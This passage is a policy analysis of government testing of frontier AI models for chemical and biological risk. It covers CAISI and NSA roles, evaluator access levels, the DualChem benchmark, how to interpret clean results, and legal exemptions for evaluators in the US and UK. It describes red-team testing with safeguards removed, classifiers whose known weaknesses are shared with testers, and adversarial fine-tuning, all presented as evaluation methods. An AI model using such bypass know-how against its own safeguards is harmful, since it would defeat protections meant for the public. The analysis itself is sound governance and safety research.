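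### CAISI or the NSA

The order does not mention CAISI, which was already testing unreleased models when Trump signed it. NIST's director is only one of the officials the agencies in charge must consult. Some administration officials complained that the order gave CAISI's work to a new group, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security officials more say. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's role. David Sacks, a White House adviser, was less concerned about who led the testing than about whether it would slow companies down.

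Cairncross and others then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the agencies carried out the order. White House officials had already made CAISI take down the announcement of its May agreements. CAISI kept testing, but Transformer found that CAISI had little influence on the June export controls, even though it seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic switched the model off.

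On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking that CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish where possible. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he credits CAISI with revealing security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and claims that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers. Under the order's vaguer wording, the director decides which models are covered, while the agencies running the process share assessments "as appropriate".

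By October the White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials into its offices, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Trump had meanwhile put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" with 120 days to recommend policy, including on biosecurity (TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*). CAISI is still part of the Commerce Department, but its senior officials increasingly report to the White House.

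There is a good case for the NSA leading tests of hacking ability, because few organisations know more about breaking into computers. That case does not extend to biology or chemistry, where an NSA analyst has no special ability to judge whether a model's advice about growing a virus is right. The agency would have to borrow experts, much as CAISI does through its task force. For these subjects, the participation of the Energy Department's laboratories and the military's chemical and biological specialists matters more than which agency leads. The choice of leader does affect what the public hears, because CAISI is a civilian body that used to publish, while intelligence agencies tend to keep their work secret.

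### What each level of access permits

A security clearance lets an evaluator see secret files but does not give them any particular access to the model. Charnock and colleagues sort the access that developers might grant into three levels, AL1 to AL3. The table's last column is an inference from what each level allows. As before, *B* is the model's capability before extra training, *p* the gain from proxy data and *r* the gain from real hazardous data.

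| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | What a test could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, including a version that does not refuse; read its reasoning; switch off classifiers | Topics left out of training, the model's standing instructions, its safeguards | *B* |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune on any data; see how probable the model finds each word | Also how the developer ran its own tests | *B* and *p*, or *r* with hazardous data |
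| AL3 | Also inspect and alter the model's internal workings; redesign the fine-tuning | Also a detailed breakdown of training data and full internal test reports | The same, with stronger attacks |

AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days for testing, and AL3 allows more. The figure comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The American order's 30 calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so a full window would just meet the European minimum. But the order provides for at most 30 days, and a developer could offer less.

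Evaluators have often had less time than AL1 specifies. AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days or AL3 access to the inside of a closed model. They believe leading developers can already provide AL2 access, because it is unlikely to create serious security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle the remaining risks.

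AL2 is the lowest level at which anyone could measure *r*, but the levels do not address how to provide this access when the data is secret. Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting a closed model by keeping its weights on the developer's servers while evaluators work through an online connection. An evaluator who used that connection to fine-tune on classified files would send the files to a commercial data centre. The developer therefore has to send the weights to wherever the files are held, and may not get the fine-tuned copy back. The developer's servers might be suitable for unclassified hazardous data, provided that any foreign engineers who run them have whatever export licences they need.

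NIST has publicly described CAISI questioning models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which matches AL1. OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond AL1 in one respect by giving both institutes several versions of their classifiers and details of known weaknesses. This helps evaluators bypass the safeguards but does not help much with *r*. Neither institute appears to have said that it fine-tuned a closed model on real hazardous data.

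### What the institutes have published on chemistry and biology

The institutes published a joint report in December 2024 on their pre-release test of OpenAI's o1, cited by Charnock and colleagues. CAISI has published no assessments since the White House's instruction in June 2026. Developers' own reports fill some of the gap, but they mostly cover protections. According to Transformer, the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. These lists do not measure how much the models know about pathogens. CAISI could also have reported vulnerabilities privately, so its absence from the lists does not prove that it found none.

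The most informative recent publication on chemistry is DualChem, a test that the company Scale AI released in October 2026 and built with CAISI under a February 2025 research agreement. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts selected questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, and doctorate-level reviewers checked them.

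Scale ran about 30 leading models on the test. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. Models that identified a question as potentially dangerous still answered it in most cases. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

DualChem uses proxy data chosen because it is ambiguous, whereas a classified test could include questions that are useful only for weapons. Scale hoped to learn how much a model helps a novice, but the published scores measure the models' answers, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices suggests that good answers do not necessarily lead novices to succeed. FedScoop does not report any fine-tuning or a human score to compare with the 67%. Scale withholds the questions from developers so that nobody can train a model on them, which makes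 the scores more trustworthy but harder for outsiders to check.

CAISI has conducted at least 40 evaluations, many of them on models with weakened safeguards. The public does not know how many concerned chemistry or biology, what data the evaluators used, how long they had, or whether they tried fine-tuning.

### How much a clean result should reassure an outsider

If a government institute announces that it tested a model and found no dangerous capability, but gives no details, how much an outsider can learn from the result depends heavily on those details. In an invented example, an outsider thinks before the test that there is a 20% chance the model is dangerous, so of 1,000 such models, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless. The test never raises a false alarm, so all 800 harmless models pass.

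| Dangerous models the test catches | Dangerous models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 100 | 900 | 11% |
| None | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

The announcement would be the same in all three rows. An outsider who does not know how the institute tested the model cannot tell whether to believe 2.4% or 11%. They could treat the first two rows as equally likely and get 7%, but that number would come from their own guess about the institute.

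The share of dangerous models that a test catches depends partly on its data. If a model becomes dangerous only after training on unpublished laboratory records, a test that uses only public questions will miss the danger every time, however skilled the testers. Testers with security clearances may also use only public questions, so their clearances don't show that the test could detect the danger. If two institutes each catch half of all dangerous models and their mistakes are unrelated, a second clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 11% to about 6%. The chance stays at 11% if both institutes use the same proxy questions and miss the same models.

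Elicitation matters as much, because a week of questioning at AL1 would have missed anything that appears only after fine-tuning. That gap matters less for closed models than for open-weight models.

The outsider also needs to know which version the institute tested. A test of the public version mainly shows whether the safeguards hold. Any result can go out of date before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may change a model so much during 20 business days of testing that the evaluators' version no longer resembles the final one. Under the June order, the government's window closes before the trusted partners get the model, and the developer can keep training it afterwards.

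Even if a test is excellent, its announced results can be misleading when the evaluator isn't independent. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them and passes every safe model. The test misses 20 dangerous models. If officials also change a third of the bad findings to passes, another 60 dangerous models pass. A model that passes then has a 9% chance of being dangerous, nearly four times what the testers believe. Critics of CAISI's move toward the White House fear something like this, according to the Associated Press report, which quotes no example of an altered finding. Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI attention and money.

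The NSA has a conflict of its own, because it wants to use the models it examines. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, and Defense One relays a report that the agency was already trying out Anthropic's Mythos. An agency that depends on a company's product has some reason to stay on good terms with the company, but also a reason to test the model thoroughly to learn what it can do.

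Disclosure determines whether outsiders can correct for any of this. It also matters to developers, who may worry more about false alarms. If the test also wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless models, it would flag 80 of them along with 180 dangerous ones, and nearly a third of the flags would be mistakes. A developer that cannot see the benchmark cannot show that its model was wrongly flagged.

### The case for testing in secret

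Only experts with security clearances can judge whether some answers, such as a weapon design, are correct. Gottheimer argues that outside testers cannot replace government reviews because they lack clearances and capacity. Publishing the questions would spoil the test, and publishing a bad result about a model already in use would show attackers which model to steal.

A release decision also needs less information than a scientific paper. Suppose that cleared staff fine-tuned a model on real hazardous data and told the developer that it stayed below the danger threshold, without saying by how much or on which tasks. That would answer the question that OpenAI's test of gpt-oss left open, and it would reveal hardly anything about the data. The officials who ran the test would know its catch rate, so the 2.4% in the example could be a sound basis for their advice even if the public received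 only a vaguer figure.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers a more modest defence. It concedes that secret safety tests for cars or medicines would inspire little confidence, but argues that the science of testing AI is too young for the government to be hiding much of value. On this view, the programme mainly gives officials early notice of what new models can do. That may justify running the programme, but it also gives the public reason to treat a clean result as weak evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to relying entirely on faith in institutions when the stakes are so high.

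There are sound reasons for partial disclosure, but they don't justify disclosing as little as the US government has. An institute could state which version of a model it tested, whether it fine-tuned the model, whether the data was real or proxy, how many days it had and who could change the conclusion, without helping anyone build a weapon. It could also estimate how often it detects dangerous knowledge by having one team secretly train such knowledge into some copies of a model and a second team try to identify those copies. The institute could publish the percentage identified and keep the test questions secret.

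The developer also has to receive the result. Under the June order, officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", and most of a company's staff have no clearance. The people who decide whether to release a model could therefore receive a verdict they cannot evaluate, which would leave them in nearly the same position as the public.

Private auditors are about to take on some of this work. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that six companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Auditors could publish more than the NSA, if their clients allow it. But Sexton expects private firms to find it harder than a government agency to get classified information, and warns that auditors who depend on developers' fees could become rubber stamps.

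## Legal exemptions for evaluators

Cleared government staff can test with material that private evaluators cannot use, but they publish little. The law could instead give private evaluators more room. OpenAI and a group of legal scholars have asked the US government to do this for weapons-related testing. Britain has passed a statute for a different subject, AI models that produce child sexual abuse images, where testers faced a criminal ban. (These are exemptions from the law, unlike the "safe harbours" in which an AI company promises not to punish researchers who break its terms of service.)

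### What OpenAI asked for

Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, sent an 11-page memo to the White House science office on 27 October 2025. Most of it is about electricity and manufacturing, but in a short passage on "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" he makes two requests.

Lehane wanted the export offices of the Commerce and State Departments to issue general authorisations for AI safety work on CBRN "and other sensitive domains", or to confirm that companies don't need authorisation. American companies could then share controlled information with "vetted personnel" without waiting for a licence. The memo does not specify who would do the vetting or to what standard.

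He also asked the Justice Department to give "responsible AI companies" immunity when they test whether their models produce child sexual abuse material. The companies would work under strict containment, using protocols approved by either the department's child exploitation section or a reputable body such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

The requests differ because the laws differ. A company can apply for an export licence, so OpenAI asked for a general one. No agency licenses anyone to make child abuse images, so a company that tests for them needs federal prosecutors to promise not to prosecute it. That promise would not bind state prosecutors, who enforce state laws.

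Neither request would give OpenAI new weapons data, because the two export offices control who may receive information but do not supply it. The request does not mention the Energy Department, which controls Restricted Data and runs the Part 810 rules on nuclear technology. The two export offices therefore could not deliver everything that the word "nuclear" in the request implies.

### Official guidance and a narrow exception

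Bloomfield and colleagues made a more detailed proposal in December 2025. They want both export offices to begin with guidance on AI biosecurity evaluations, which would:

- confirm that genuine evaluations serve US national security;
- explain which licences suit this work, including ones that last several years;
- set up faster reviews with guaranteed response times;
- confirm that testing a model does not break the ban on Americans assisting biological weapons programmes.

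The offices would then write a licence exception into the Commerce Department's rules (EAR) and a matching exemption into the State Department's (ITAR). Approved organisations could test models, and fix the weaknesses they found, without a licence for each foreign specialist. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limiting the exemptions to people from low-risk countries and requiring organisations to screen staff, follow biosecurity protocols, keep evaluation records for the government and accept periodic audits. They recommend similar treatment for chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, which developers usually run at the same time.

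Guidance is easier to issue than a regulatory exception, but it may not protect a company for long. Many export lawyers thought, for example, that the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic contradicted the department's earlier advice. An exception would be safer to rely on, because the department would have to publish an amended rule to remove it.

The exception's effect would depend on which countries counted as low-risk. If the list matched the Australia Group, the EAR exception would change little, since nationals of those countries can already see much dual-use biology without a licence. The ITAR exemption would help more, because even British and Canadian evaluators now need State Department authorisation. To help a South African evaluator, the government would have to screen the individual instead of relying on nationality. I think it should, at least for dual-use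 data, because nationality is weak evidence of whether someone will leak a file.

The most prominent export decisions of 2026 did not grant these requests. The June order had no exception for safety testing. When the Commerce Department eased the order, it let listed organisations and their foreign employees use one model, so it can evidently authorise people by group. In Congress, the American AI Security Act would give more testing to the NSA rather than free private evaluators to do it.

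Export licences are ordinarily confidential, and officials can answer a company's question by private letter, so a large developer may already have a broad authorisation that its competitors don't know about. Published guidance would at least give everyone the same information about what is allowed.

### Britain's testing power

It is a crime in Britain to make, possess or share indecent images of children, including realistic AI-generated ones. A tester who gets a model to produce such an image may therefore have committed the offence that the test was meant to prevent. Some of these offences have a defence for preventing crime, but a company would have to prove it in court after being charged.

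Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test for this material. Developers could train a model to refuse, but they could not safely test whether it would.

The government's crime bill already contained a narrow power to authorise testing. On 12 November 2025 ministers proposed a wider one that also covers extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and advice on grooming children. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, and the testing provisions came into force on 29 June.

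DIGIT, a technology news site, reported the proposal as if the government had already approved charities and technology companies to run tests. But section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) only lets the government create a defence, which takes several more steps:

1. Ministers write regulations, consulting the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers.
2. Both Houses of Parliament vote on the regulations.
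3. The Secretary of State authorises particular testers and sets their conditions, without a further vote.

The government has the legal power to make the regulations but does not appear to have done so yet. Until it does, no company can use the defence.

The Act does not list who may qualify. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes organisations with "a legitimate need" to test or investigate the technology, and allows for testers inside government departments. AISI, the British testing institute, could therefore qualify. It would probably need to, because the Act's defences for state bodies cover the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom, but not AISI.

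The regulations may let ministers change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees to cover their costs, and fine testers who break their conditions. A minister promised the House of Lords "strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Important details, such as where testers must keep the images and how soon they must delete them, have not yet been set. The Home Office wants them in regulations so that it can revise them as the technology changes. That is reasonable, but Parliament gave ministers the power before anyone could judge the safeguards.

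### Testing outputs and training on the material

The same Act makes it an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI image generator intended for child abuse images. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet explains that offenders take ordinary models and train them on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child. An evaluator who copied this attack in adversarial fine-tuning, to find the worst case, would be making the banned generator. This offence had not come into force by late August 2026, but the older laws on possessing the images already applied.

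The testing defence might cover an experiment that trains a model on abuse images. The Act lets ministers protect activities "in connection with" testing whether a model could produce the material, and the list of offences includes adapting a generator. But Hanson's letter and the Home Office memorandum discuss finding out what models can produce, and neither proposes training a model on abuse images. Ministers would have good reason to refuse, because the training would reuse pictures of real victims and the resulting model would be valuable to offenders if it leaked.

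If the regulations only allow authorised testers to question models, the testers will learn *B*, a model's capability before extra training. They might also measure *p* by training on lawful images, if the conditions allow it. They could not measure *r*, the gain from training on the real material, even though the factsheet describes offenders who train models on it.

Under US export law, an American may train a model on a company's unpublished pathogen file, but a foreign colleague may need a licence to read the file or the model's answers. A British-style permission to test outputs would help with the answers but would not cover the file, so an American exemption needs to mention training data explicitly.

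### What else would carry over to weapons data

One British authorisation can exempt an evaluator from many laws. For England and Wales alone, the Act lists 12 provisions in eight statutes, and ministers can amend the list by regulations. An American evaluator who asks a model about every stage of a biological attack may need approval from both export offices, and neither can waive the other's rules. Congress could let one department authorise a test under both regimes, which would save more time than speeding up each office's reviews.

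The power to suspend a named tester would also work well for AI testing. The government could respond to carelessness without prosecuting, and the tester would have a document to show a company lawyer who is worried about the work.

Deletion is less useful for weapons information than for abuse images, because a tester who has read a workable method for making a pathogen can remember it and explain it to somebody else. The conditions for weapons testing therefore have to limit who reads the answers as well as where the files are stored.

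Weapons answers are also harder to mark than abuse images, which testers can usually recognise by sight. Only an expert can tell whether a weapons answer is right, and confirming that it is right is itself hazardous. An exemption could let the expert speak to foreign colleagues, but it would be better for the expert to share only a score, not the marked answers.

### Who would qualify

Lehane's phrase "responsible AI companies" would need a legal definition, and one based on size or reputation would favour firms like OpenAI. The cost of the safeguards would also favour them. Suppose screening, record-keeping and audits cost $300,000 a year. A developer that runs 30 evaluations a year would pay $10,000 for each, while a nonprofit that runs three would pay $100,000 for each. British fees could have the same effect on a child safety charity.

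AI developers hire outside evaluators for some of the work. Bloomfield and colleagues name Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights among them, and describe the field as small. If only developers qualified for an exemption, they could assemble better teams to test their own models while independent evaluators still waited for licences. An exemption should let evaluators apply in their own right, and a shared secure facility could spread the cost.

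In the same OpenAI memo, Lehane also asks for something much broader, which is that companies partnering with CAISI, the government's testing centre, get liability protections such as relief from state laws on frontier model safety. That would reward testing by reducing the rules on what a company releases. It is separate from letting a Canadian biologist read a transcript, and a government could grant that narrow exemption while refusing the broad one.

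Bloomfield and colleagues want the export agencies to make testing easier while preserving developers' incentive to do it. A developer should therefore remain liable if its released model gives controlled information to foreign users. But the record-keeping condition would then add to the evidence that already makes company lawyers wary of testing, and the paper does not resolve this problem. I would bar prosecutors from using the records to punish the test itself, but let them use the records against a company that released the model anyway.

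### The risk of leaks

The best argument against an exemption is that every extra person who reads hazardous data could leak it. But export rules are a poor defence against leaks in general, because they don't stop an untrained, unscreened American employee from opening the file. An exemption that required screening for everyone on the team, including Americans, could make the data safer than it is now, even with a few more foreign readers.

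The audit condition could create a security risk, because organisations would have to keep evaluation records for inspection, and those records might include a model's most dangerous answers. The longer a company kept them, the more there would be to steal. To reduce this risk, the company could keep its logs and scores and deposit the dangerous answers with the government.

How much leak risk is worth accepting depends on how much testing the current rules prevent, and there is little public evidence on that. The evidence supports issuing guidance quickly and granting licences faster more clearly than it supports a wide exemption. I find the ITAR exemption for screened allies the easiest part of the wider proposal to defend, because those evaluators face a gap in the existing rules and their governments often share the same secrets already.

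### Data that only governments hold

| Material | What an export exemption would change | What an evaluator might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own unpublished pathogen data | Foreign specialists could help sooner | Enough data, or the right kind |
| Another laboratory's data | The same | The owner's consent |
| Answers a model works out for itself | The team could discuss them without separate licences | A reliable way to mark them |
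| Restricted Data | Almost nothing | Clearances, an approved facility and the government's cooperation |

In the first two rows, the exemption would give an American team better colleagues, who might choose better data or notice that the training had gone wrong. That could change a test's result, but it would not give the team access to any new kind of data.

If Congress exempted evaluators from the Atomic Energy Act's penalties, they would still have no Restricted Data to train on, because officials would have no duty to release the files. Existing law already lets the Energy Department run such an experiment with cleared staff if it wants to.
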